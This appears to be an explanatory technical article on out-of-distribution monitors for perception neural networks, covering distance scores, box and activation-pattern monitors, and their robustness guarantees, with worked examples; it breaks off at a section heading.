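# Out-of-distribution monitors for neural networks and the robustness of their guarantees

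## What is an out-of-distribution monitor, and what can be guaranteed about it?

An out-of-distribution monitor is a program that runs beside a trained neural network and raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the network's training data. Inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution, and all others are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. A network learns from examples, and nobody specifies in advance which inputs it can handle. It will return an answer for any image of the right size, even a kind that never occurred in training. After an alarm, the rest of the system can, for example, slow a vehicle, switch to another sensor or call a human.

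Most of this work concerns machines that can hurt people. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) surveys monitors for self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones over cities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also covers aircraft autopilots, marine vehicles, and robots in factories and hospitals. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) builds monitors around a network that finds the runway in images taken during a landing approach. It also notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has stressed the need for OOD monitoring. These monitors have often been proposed for such machines rather than used on them. For example, the runway images were synthetic, and *Provably-Robust Runtime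 Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) tested a driving monitor on a laboratory race track.

### Why networks answer confidently on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier computes one score per class. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. The largest of these is the network's confidence. Checking for low confidence often fails to detect unfamiliar inputs. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to read handwritten digits, then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of the pictures received a probability between 0.95 and 1 for some digit.

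A network small enough to compute by hand has the same defect. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The feature vector φ(x) of an input x consists of the activations of the monitored neurons on x, so here φ(x) = (h1, h2). Suppose the training data consist of three inputs, a, b and c, and two more inputs, v and u, arrive later.

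| Input | (x1, x2) | Feature vector φ(x) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | training |
| b | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | training |
| c | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | training |
| v | (1, 0.1) | (1.1, 0.9) | test, close to a |
| u | (1.6, 0.75) | (2.35, 0.85) | test, close to no training input |

Now suppose h1 and h2 are used directly as the scores of two classes. On u the scores differ by 1.5, so softmax gives a confidence of 82%. On a and c, which are in the training data, the scores tie and the confidence is 50%. Multiplying u by 4 gives the input (6.4, 3), which is even farther from the training data, and the confidence rises to 99.8%.

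Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as an input x is scaled up to αx, for almost every direction x. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and computes an affine function f(z) = Vz + d in each, where the matrix V has one row per class. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one that it never leaves as α grows. In that region, the score of class k is α(V_k · x) + d_k, so the gap between two class scores grows in proportion to α and the softmax probability of the highest-scoring class tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two rows of V are identical. Temperature scaling, a common fix that divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax, slows this increase in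 confidence but does not stop it.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image therefore cannot be moved infinitely far. The clothing experiment is better evidence for images. They also show that the problem depends on the kind of network. In a radial basis function network, scores are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training inputs, so far from those inputs the network assigns nearly equal confidence to every class.

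A separate cause is that different inputs can produce the same features. In the small network, (0, 3) and (1, 2) both give (3, 0), because ReLU sets the negative difference to zero. No program that reads only φ(x) can tell two such inputs apart. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), a paper on picking medical terms out of text, cites a 2021 finding by Pearce and colleagues that this overlap in the last layer does more harm than confidence that keeps growing far from the data.

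### What a monitor reads and how it decides

Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors by which of three places they sit in. An input monitor examines the raw data before the network processes it. For example, the OOD monitor that Dario and colleagues built for runway images measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. Such a monitor works without access to the network, but for the same reason it can miss inputs that the particular network handles poorly. An output monitor compares the softmax confidence, or a variant of it, with a cut-off. This takes almost no computation, but the monitor inherits the overconfidence described above. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) lists warnings, going back to 2016, against treating softmax output as a measure of a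 model's uncertainty.

A monitor reads φ(x) from the hidden layers, between the input and the output. Layers close to the output carry features that are more meaningful than pixels and have not yet been reduced to a handful of class scores. There is no agreed rule for choosing which layer to read, and Ferreira and colleagues found that different layers and methods perform best on different datasets.

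A monitor usually reduces what it reads to a score s(x), which is larger for less familiar inputs, and raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Some scores are distances in feature space, such as the Mahalanobis distance or the distance to the nearest neighbours. Box monitors instead enclose the training features in a region and raise an alarm when an input's features fall outside it. In the small network, let s(x) be the distance from φ(x) to the closest of the three training feature vectors. Then s(v) = 0.14, where the closest vector is φ(a), and s(u) = 0.67, where it is φ(b). With τ = 0.5, the monitor flags u but not v.

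A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that raise an alarm, and its detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that do. Lowering τ can raise either rate but never reduces one. Cheng considers even a 1% false-alarm rate unacceptable for driving. At ten camera frames a second, which Cheng and colleagues consider realistic, that rate means a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

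Researchers often report the AUROC, a single number that does not depend on the choice of τ. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores as less familiar than a random in-distribution input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC is convenient for comparing scores but less useful for deciding whether to deploy one, because the vehicle will run at one particular threshold. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers state the requirement as a false-alarm rate at a specified detection rate.

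The kind of OOD input also matters. Under covariate shift, the classes are known but their appearance changes, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. Under semantic shift, the input shows a class that is absent from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road when the network has no class for dogs. The network may still classify the night images correctly, but it cannot classify the dog correctly. The terms are not quite settled. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog a "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known objects with new attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes, while Dario and colleagues use "semantic shift" for both new classes and new attributes.

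Networks classify some OOD inputs correctly and some in-distribution inputs incorrectly, so an unfamiliar input is not necessarily a misclassified one. For this reason, Dario and colleagues prefer to call monitors of hidden layers "out-of-model-scope" monitors rather than OOD monitors. An unusual feature vector may come from an unusual input or from a network error on an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases. Most of the literature still uses the older name. Every guarantee below likewise concerns when the monitor raises an alarm, not whether the network's answer is correct.

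### Three different guarantees

A test set gives rates for the inputs in it, while a proof about small changes covers every input near a given one, tested or not. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the proof covers, so it must be stated with the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one input value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Moving from b to u changes the two inputs by 0.4 and 0.25, which is a change of 0.4 in ℓ∞ and 0.47 in ℓ2. The difference is far greater for images. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values, and shifting each by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in ℓ∞ and 0.55 in ℓ2.

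A no-alarm guarantee is a proof that the monitor raises no alarm on any input within the budget of a familiar input x: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then s(x′) ≤ τ. Cheng wanted one because tiny changes in daylight on the race track set off alarms although nothing unusual was happening. He proves the contrapositive, that if his monitor raises an alarm, no training input lies within the budget of the current input. In the small network, v differs from a by 0.1 in one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ guarantee around a with ε = 0.1 means the monitor can't flag v. The guarantee doesn't establish whether the monitor would ever flag u, or anything else. A program that never raises an alarm satisfies it for every training input and every ε, but is useless. Real monitors can come close to this, and Cheng reports that some of his had a false-alarm rate of zero and raised only a few warnings of any kind.

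A stay-flagged guarantee is a proof that a flagged input u remains flagged under every change within the budget ε, so that s(x′) > τ whenever ‖x′ − u‖ ≤ ε. It protects against an attacker who slightly alters an out-of-distribution image to get it past the monitor. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained a classifier on ten classes of small photographs and gave it a picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of them. They proved that the classifier's confidence stays below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of that picture in the ℓ∞ norm. With ten classes, complete uncertainty would be 10%. A monitor that flags any image with confidence below, say, 30% would therefore flag all of those images.

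The guarantee does not limit how many familiar inputs the monitor flags, so a program that always raises an alarm satisfies it. Training can also push a network toward flagging familiar inputs. Some of the OOD training pictures resembled the ten known classes, and when Bitterwolf and colleagues enforced the bound on all the OOD pictures, confidence also fell on a significant part of the in-distribution images. They fixed this by enforcing the bound only on the easier pictures. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) deliberately excludes attacks that start from a familiar image, to avoid any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

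A false-alarm-rate guarantee is a statistical bound on the share of in-distribution inputs that raise an alarm, P(s(X) > τ) ≤ α. It guarantees nothing about any single input or its neighbours. Engineers obtain it by scoring in-distribution examples held back from training and setting τ from those scores, for instance with conformal p-values, which rank a new score among the held-back ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that the usual bound holds only on average over all possible held-back sets, so an engineer with an unlucky set can get a false-alarm rate above α. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls such guarantees "not strong" for that reason. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter bound that holds for the particular set collected, with a probability the engineer chooses.

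Even the stricter version does not limit how many OOD inputs the monitor misses. Familiar data are enough to set the false-alarm rate, but, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) observes, balancing false alarms against missed OOD inputs requires examples of OOD inputs, which are generally unavailable. For example, a monitor that ignores its input and raises an alarm at random 1% of the time exactly meets a 1% false-alarm guarantee, but it detects only 1% of OOD inputs and has an AUROC of 0.5.

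Proving both a no-alarm guarantee and a stay-flagged guarantee for the same monitor rules out the useless programs that always or never raise an alarm, but it limits how large the two budgets can be together. In the small network, the point halfway between b and u is (1.8, 0.875), which lies 0.2 from each of them in the ℓ∞ norm. With ε = 0.2 around both, the monitor would have to both stay silent and raise an alarm at that point. Equal budgets for b and u must therefore be below 0.2, regardless of the proof technique or the size of the network.

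## How do distance scores decide that an input is far from the training data?

A distance score compares the feature vector of a new input with those of the training data. The two most common kinds are the Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance to the average feature vector of the closest class, and the nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance to individual training examples. The two scores can differ on which of two inputs is farther from the training data. Neither works when the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones.

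### Why the distance is between features and not pixels

Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether an image is familiar. Brightening every value of a 32 by 32 colour image by 0.1 moves it a Euclidean distance of 5.5. Repainting a 3 by 3 block from black to white moves it only 5.2, although that block might contain an entire distant pedestrian. The later layers of a trained classifier tend to respond less to overall brightness and more to features that distinguish the classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) score an input by how far it would have to move before the network classified it differently. They report that measuring this distance in the last hidden layer separates familiar from OOD images better than measuring it in pixels, and takes less time.

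The number of values measured also affects how much memory and computation the Mahalanobis score needs, because the score uses a matrix with one row and one column for each value. This matrix would have about 23 billion entries for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, but only about a million for 1,024 features.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues proposed this score for OOD detection in 2018. An engineer first runs the N training examples through the network and averages the feature vectors of each class c, which gives the class mean μ_c. Subtracting from every feature vector the mean of its own class leaves a set of deviations. The engineer pools the deviations of all classes into one shared covariance matrix, where y_i is the class of example x_i:

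S = (1/N) × the sum over i of (φ(x_i) − μ_{y_i})(φ(x_i) − μ_{y_i})ᵀ

The diagonal of S holds the variance of each feature around the class means, and the other entries record which features rise and fall together. The distance from a new input x to class c is then

d_c(x) = √[(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)]

Multiplying by the inverse of S scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction, so a deviation of 1 counts for more in a feature that varies little. The score is the distance to the closest class, s(x) = min_c d_c(x). Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change how inputs are ranked.

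Researchers usually set the threshold τ so that 95% of held-out familiar images score below it. The resulting 5% false-alarm rate is a convention for comparing scores and is far too high for a vehicle. The papers below report the share of OOD inputs that a monitor misses at this threshold.

In the small network, three training inputs are too few to divide into classes, so we treat them as one class. Their mean feature vector is (2, 1.33), and S is diagonal, with variances 2/3 and 2/9. The features of input a differ from the mean by −1 and −0.33. Squaring these differences and dividing by the variances gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the Mahalanobis distance of a is √2, or 1.414. Inputs b and c have the same distance, as always happens with three points in two dimensions. The squared distance is 1.215 + 0.845 = 2.06 for v and 0.184 + 1.051 = 1.235 for u.

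### The nearest-neighbour score

Sun and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2022 that needs no means or covariance. The monitor stores the training feature vectors and scores an input by the distance from φ(x) to its k-th nearest stored vector. The threshold again comes from held-out familiar data. With k = 1, a single odd training image makes any input near it look familiar, and a larger k reduces that risk. Storing and searching a large training set takes a lot of memory and computation, so the monitor may store only a sample of it.

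| Input | Feature vector | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest training point | Distance to second-nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | (1.1, 0.9) | 1.435 | 0.141 | 1.421 |
| u | (2.35, 0.85) | 1.111 | 0.667 | 1.202 |

With k = 1, u is much farther from the training data than v by the nearest-neighbour score, but v is farther by the Mahalanobis score. A Mahalanobis threshold of 1.42 would flag v but not u or any of the three training points, whereas the earlier nearest-neighbour threshold of 0.5 flagged u but not v.

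The Mahalanobis score summarises the training data as an oval cloud that is densest at its mean. No training point lies near the mean, but u does, so u gets a lower score than any training point. The features of v are almost the same as those of a, which lies at the edge of the cloud, but v is 0.1 closer to the mean in the first feature and 0.1 farther from it in the second. The second feature has only a third of the variance of the first, so the difference in that feature affects the score more, and v scores higher than a.

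Three points aren't enough to tell which score is right about u, because the empty middle may be a real gap in the data or a part of the class that nobody sampled. The choice of k matters even here, since with k = 2 the nearest-neighbour score also ranks v as less familiar than u.

### What the scores assume, and where the assumptions fail

The Mahalanobis score fits the data well if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes have the same covariance. The second condition fails on large image classifiers. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, used features from a vision transformer to estimate a covariance matrix for each of the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet. The differences between pairs of these matrices were systematically larger than between matrices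 simulated from a single shared covariance. Some classes were more spread out than average in almost every direction, and others less.

A separate covariance matrix for each class is hard to estimate. With 768 features, each matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and ImageNet has little more than a thousand images per class. Linderman and colleagues therefore propose giving each class its own matrix but using a common prior to pull the estimates towards a matrix shared by all classes.

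A few strange training images can also distort S. If they quadruple the variance in some direction, any deviation in that direction counts half as much as before. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* that OOD inputs lying in such a direction are then mistaken for familiar ones. They recompute S for every new input, reducing the variance along that input's own features. They do this only in directions where the training data vary little, so that the change doesn't disturb the main structure of the classes.

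The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but it applies one threshold everywhere. Ordinary images in a thinly sampled class lie far from their neighbours and set off false alarms, while an OOD input in a dense region can be unusual by local standards and still fall below the threshold. Plain Euclidean distance also weights features by their raw size, so one feature with large but uninformative variation can dominate the result.

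Avoiding Gaussian assumptions seems to help on small photographs. Stoica and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes, using four sets of OOD images. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score missed 24% of OOD images on average and the Mahalanobis score missed 33%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 53% and 74%.

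### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The Mahalanobis score works very well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this variation to the length of the feature vectors, ‖φ(x)‖, which they call the feature norm. One of their comparisons uses NINCO, a set of OOD images that its creators checked for objects from ImageNet classes. The score missed 58.2% of these images with a Swin transformer that has 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, but only 31.3% with an older vision transformer that has 84.5% accuracy.

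If the features were Gaussian, the length of the feature vector would hardly vary within a class, because the squared length is a sum over many features whose random deviations largely cancel. For 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the length is almost always between 30 and 34. Müller and Hein drew artificial feature vectors from the Gaussians fitted to the Swin network and found the expected narrow range. The lengths of the network's real feature vectors varied far more, both within classes and between them. In the older transformer, the lengths varied roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

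This variation biases the score. In the Swin network, inputs with longer feature vectors got higher scores, whether or not they were familiar. Detection got worse when Müller and Hein artificially shortened the feature vectors of OOD images, and improved when they lengthened them.

A shared covariance can make an unusual input look ordinary. Suppose a single feature has mean 1 and variance 0.1 in class P, and mean 10 and variance 4 in class Q. With equally many examples of each class, the shared variance is 2.05. An input with feature value 0 is then 0.7 standard deviations from the mean of P, but it would be 3.2 standard deviations away using P's own variance.

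Single-coloured images, such as all-black ones, often produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors, so the Mahalanobis score can miss them even though any person would reject them at once.

The repair is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of OOD images. On average, the share of missed images fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for the nearest-neighbour score. For the Swin network on NINCO, it fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images, counting a test as failed if the monitor missed at least 10% of the images. Three networks that failed 5, 10 and 14 of these tests before the repair failed none after it.

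Normalising made results worse for three of the 44 networks. Two were vision transformers whose feature lengths already fitted the Gaussian model, so there was little to correct. The third was a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, whose share of missed images rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports the opposite result for a ResNet-50 with a different set of trained weights, where normalising cut the share from 84% to 45%. This suggests that the training matters here at least as much as the architecture.

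False alarms were also spread more evenly across classes after the repair. At the 5% threshold, the Swin network's false alarms came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before the repair and 728 after it. An overall false-alarm rate can therefore hide classes that repeatedly trigger the monitor.

After normalisation, the best of the 44 networks still missed 17.7% of OOD images. Some of these misses may be due to errors in the test data, because most of the OOD sets contain some images of familiar classes. The improvement on NINCO, which has no such images, was larger than the average over all five sets.

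Normalising also discards information. In the small network, the feature vectors of a and c, (1, 1) and (2, 2), become identical. The nearest-neighbour distance of u drops to 0.03 and that of v to 0.10, so u now scores as closer to the training data than v, even with k = 1. Multiplying u by 4 also multiplies its features by 4, and normalising cancels the change exactly, so a monitor that uses only normalised features gives u and 4u the same score. Müller and Hein's results show that normalising is usually still worthwhile on real image networks, where feature length worsens the Mahalanobis score more often than it improves it. The nearest-neighbour score commonly uses normalised features too.

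### Which score works when

Kim and Yoon add a second signal to the normalised Mahalanobis score. A familiar image usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the classes vary a lot. An OOD image tends to lie at a middling distance from every class. If D_c(x) is the squared distance to class c, their score is

s(x) = min_c D_c(x) − α × (variance of D_c(x) over the classes)

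where α is a weight that the engineer chooses. For example, take two inputs whose squared distance to the closest of ten classes is 5. If the other nine distances are all 20, the variance is 20.25, and if they are all 9 it is 1.44. The ordinary score treats the two inputs alike, while the new one gives the second a higher score.

The theory behind this comes from neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class contract towards their mean, and the class means gradually become equally far apart. In the limit, a familiar input has a squared distance of 0 to its own class mean and K² to each of the other C − 1 class means, where K is the distance between class means. The variance of these C squared distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C². Kim and Yoon prove that an OOD input has a lower variance if its features are close enough to a right angle with every class mean.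 They acknowledge that nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will arrive, so an engineer can't check whether those inputs meet this condition.

The table gives the AUROCs that Kim and Yoon measured, averaged over six OOD sets for the CIFAR networks and five for ImageNet.

| Training data and network | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 0.908 | 0.911 |
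| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.784 | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.838 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.805 | 0.665 | 0.871 | 0.882 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 0.858 | 0.871 | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.882 |

The nearest-neighbour score performs best only on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere, most of the gain comes from normalising, and the variance term adds about 0.01 or less. The variance term adds the least, 0.003, on ViT-B, which has 768 features. The theory assumes that all class means are equally far apart, which for 1,000 classes requires at least 999 dimensions, so ViT-B cannot meet this assumption. Used alone, the variance is a weak score, with an AUROC of 0.599 on ImageNet.

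Kim and Yoon chose α using OOD images. For the ImageNet networks, these images came from a separate part of a collection that also supplied one of the five test sets. An engineer without such images would have to guess α, and a bad guess makes detection worse. On the ResNet-50, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the AUROC on the tuning images from 0.928 to 0.893. A variant that uses a ratio and needs no α did slightly better than the tuned score on that network, but Kim and Yoon have not proved a comparable result for it.

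A broader comparison makes it harder to recommend any one score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on small images, and grouped the OOD sets by how much they differed from the training data. On convolutional networks, scores computed from the class outputs did best on the most similar OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the difference grew. On transformers, most of the strongest scores measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training features vary.

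Normalising the features improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on one type of convolutional network and 61% on transformers. On small images, the normalised score was still rarely among the best. On ImageNet, it was the single best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, while the original version was best in 6%. The plain nearest-neighbour score was not among the 22 scores compared.

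Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would work well for a new network without using any OOD images. Their predictor shortlisted scores based on eight measurements of neural collapse, all taken on the training data. They trained it on one family of convolutional networks, and it worked well on another. But on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, its shortlists did about as well as random shortlists of the same length. An engineer with one of those networks still needs OOD examples to choose between scores.

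### Feature collapse and distance-aware training

The small network lost some information when (0, 3) and (1, 2) overlapped, and it can lose a whole input in the same way. Suppose the network has a third input, x3, with a weight of zero in both neurons. Then φ(x) is the same whether x3 is 0 or 1,000. If x3 was always 0 in training, no score computed from these features can detect that it has changed.

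This is usually called feature collapse. It differs from neural collapse, in which the features of training examples from one class gather around their mean. Ordinary training encourages feature collapse because it doesn't reward preserving information that doesn't help tell the known classes apart. Discarding some of that information is desirable. For example, a classifier that ignores overall brightness works in more kinds of weather, but a monitor that uses its features can't treat unusual brightness as a warning sign.

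Distance-aware training tries to keep the features sensitive to the input. The aim is a pair of bounds that hold for any two inputs x and x′, with 0 < L1 ≤ L2:

L1 ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L2 ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops small input changes from causing large feature changes. Spectral normalisation, a common tool, divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This limits L2, and certificates for distance scores build on the same kind of limit. However, it does not keep L1 above zero. In the small network, dividing the weights by a constant leaves the zero weights on x3 at zero.

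The lower bound comes from residual layers, which compute x + g(x) from an input x. If training keeps the Lipschitz constant of g at some c below 1, g can cancel at most a fraction c of the distance between two inputs, so at least 1 − c of it remains. A change in x3 now reaches the output. But the guarantee weakens quickly with depth, and with c = 0.5, ten such layers guarantee only about a thousandth of the original distance. The bound fails for layers that reduce the number of values, because a linear layer that turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features must map some changes of the image to zero, whatever its weights.

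SNGP (Liu et al., 2020) combines spectral normalisation of residual layers with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. DUQ (van Amersfoort et al., 2020) learns a centre for each class and lowers its confidence as an input's features move away from the closest centre. During training, it also penalises the network for reacting too little or too much to small input changes.

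Postels and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that methods of this family detect OOD inputs well and scale to realistic vision tasks, but that their uncertainty estimates become unreliable as the input distribution shifts. Preserving pixel distances more faithfully, as these methods aim to do, also brings back some of the sensitivity to brightness that made pixels a poor basis for a monitor.

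Retraining is also often impractical. As Müller and Hein point out, the strongest image networks are first trained on very large datasets, some of them not public, so most engineers cannot repeat the training with extra constraints. They have to use the existing features, which leave out whatever the network has learned to ignore.

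## How do monitors that enclose the training data decide?

Some monitors store a region of feature space that contains every training feature vector, and raise an alarm when the features of a new input fall outside it. The region can be a box, a union of boxes or a set of on-off patterns. An alarm proves that the input's features differ from those of every training example, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that they are similar, because large parts of the region can lie far from any training example.

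### The min-max box

The simplest region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, which takes one pass over the training data to compute. For each monitored neuron j, the engineer records the smallest activation m_j and the largest activation M_j in the training data. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm unless m_j ≤ φ_j(x) ≤ M_j for every j. For d neurons, the monitor stores 2d numbers and makes at most 2d comparisons per input, regardless of the size of the training set.

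In the small network, the training feature vectors are (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 2), so the box spans [1, 3] in h1 and [1, 2] in h2. The features of v are (1.1, 0.9) and those of u are (2.35, 0.85). Both h1 values are in range, but both h2 values are below 1, so the monitor flags both v and u. At the thresholds used earlier, each of the two distance scores flagged only one of them.

The alarm on v is a nuisance, because v is almost the same as a. Since a lies on the lower edge of the box, even a tiny drop in h2 leads outside. Every box has training examples on its edges, because those examples determine the edges. Engineers can widen the box by a margin, and computing that margin from the perturbation budget is one way to prove a no-alarm guarantee.

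Ordinary inputs also sometimes fall outside the box. If n training examples and one new example come from the same distribution, the new example's value for a given feature can be above all the training values or below them all, each with probability at most 1/(n + 1). The chance that at least one of d features is out of range is therefore at most 2d/(n + 1). This bound is 1.3% for 40 neurons and 6,000 examples, but 17% for 84 neurons and 1,000 examples.

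### Several boxes per class

One box around all the data also encloses the empty space between the classes. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build separate boxes for each class in three steps:

1. Run the training examples of the class through the network and keep the feature vectors of those that it classifies correctly.
2. Split these vectors into clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups vectors around k centres. Increase k until another cluster hardly reduces the squared distances to the centres.
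3. Draw the tightest box around each cluster.

The network predicts a class for each input, and the monitor checks only the boxes of that class. It accepts the input if at least one of them contains the feature vector. An engineer can also give several layers their own boxes and require every layer to accept the input.

The number of clusters affects which inputs the monitor flags. In the small network, putting a and c in one cluster and b in another gives the box [1, 2] × [1, 2] and the single point (3, 1). With three clusters, every box is a single point, so the monitor flags every input whose features aren't identical to those of a, b or c.

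Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, measure how much space the clustering removes. They divide the box around all n points into n equal intervals per feature and count the cells that the clusters' boxes touch. In their example, five points in two dimensions give 25 cells, and the boxes around two clusters touch 7 of them, a coverage of 0.28.

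Wu and colleagues also build boxes from the training examples that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts a feature vector that lies only in boxes for correct predictions, returns "uncertain" if it lies in boxes of both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. Frequent overlaps mean that the boxes are too coarse, or that the features don't separate the network's correct predictions from its mistakes.

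### On-off activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each monitored ReLU neuron is on (positive) or off (zero), so each input produces a string of bits, one per neuron. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all the training images that the network classified correctly. It also accepts patterns within a Hamming distance of γ from a stored one, meaning that at most γ bits differ. The engineer adds these patterns in γ rounds, each of which adds every pattern one bit away from those already in the set. For three neurons and the single pattern 001, the first round adds 101, 011 and 000.

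All three training inputs of the small network turn both neurons on, so the only stored pattern is 11. The inputs v, u and 4u also give this pattern, so the monitor flags none of them. With γ = 0 it flags the input (0, 3), whose features (3, 0) give the pattern 10. With γ = 2 it accepts all four possible patterns, so it never flags any input.

A plain list of accepted patterns soon becomes too long, since each stored pattern of 40 neurons has 820 others that differ from it by at most two bits. The monitor instead uses a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph in which each node tests one neuron. A lookup starts at the top, follows one branch if the neuron is on and the other if it is off, and ends at "accept" or "reject". The diagram merges identical parts and omits tests that don't affect the answer. No path tests the same neuron twice, so a lookup takes at most 40 steps for 40 neurons, even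 if the diagram holds millions of patterns.

The diagram also makes it easy to add the neighbours of all the patterns at once. An operation called existential quantification removes the test of one neuron, so the diagram accepts either value for that neuron. Applying this operation to each neuron separately and taking the union of the results completes one round.

Memory limits this method, because the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at about 200 neurons. In larger layers, they use the gradient of a class's score to find the neurons that affect it most, and monitor only those.

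They tested the method on one network that classifies handwritten digits and another that classifies German traffic signs. The digit monitor covered 40 neurons. The traffic-sign monitor covered only the stop sign and a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. The table gives the results on validation images.

| Network | Tolerance γ | Images with an unseen pattern | Share of those that the network misclassified |
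|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The traffic-sign network misclassifies only 3.27% of images, yet at zero tolerance about a third of the images produced unseen patterns. Twenty-one neurons have about two million possible patterns, so an ordinary stop sign can easily produce one that never occurred in training. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images. If that was the sample size, the last figure comes from 6 mistakes among 11 alarms, too few for a reliable estimate.

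At a higher tolerance, each alarm is more likely to indicate a mistake by the network, but the monitor misses more of the mistakes. The digit network misclassifies 1.19% of images. Multiplying the last two columns and dividing by this error rate shows that the monitor flagged 69% of the mistakes at γ = 0, 37% at γ = 1 and only 16% at γ = 2. All the images were in-distribution, so these figures don't measure how well the monitor detects OOD inputs.

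### What "sound" means

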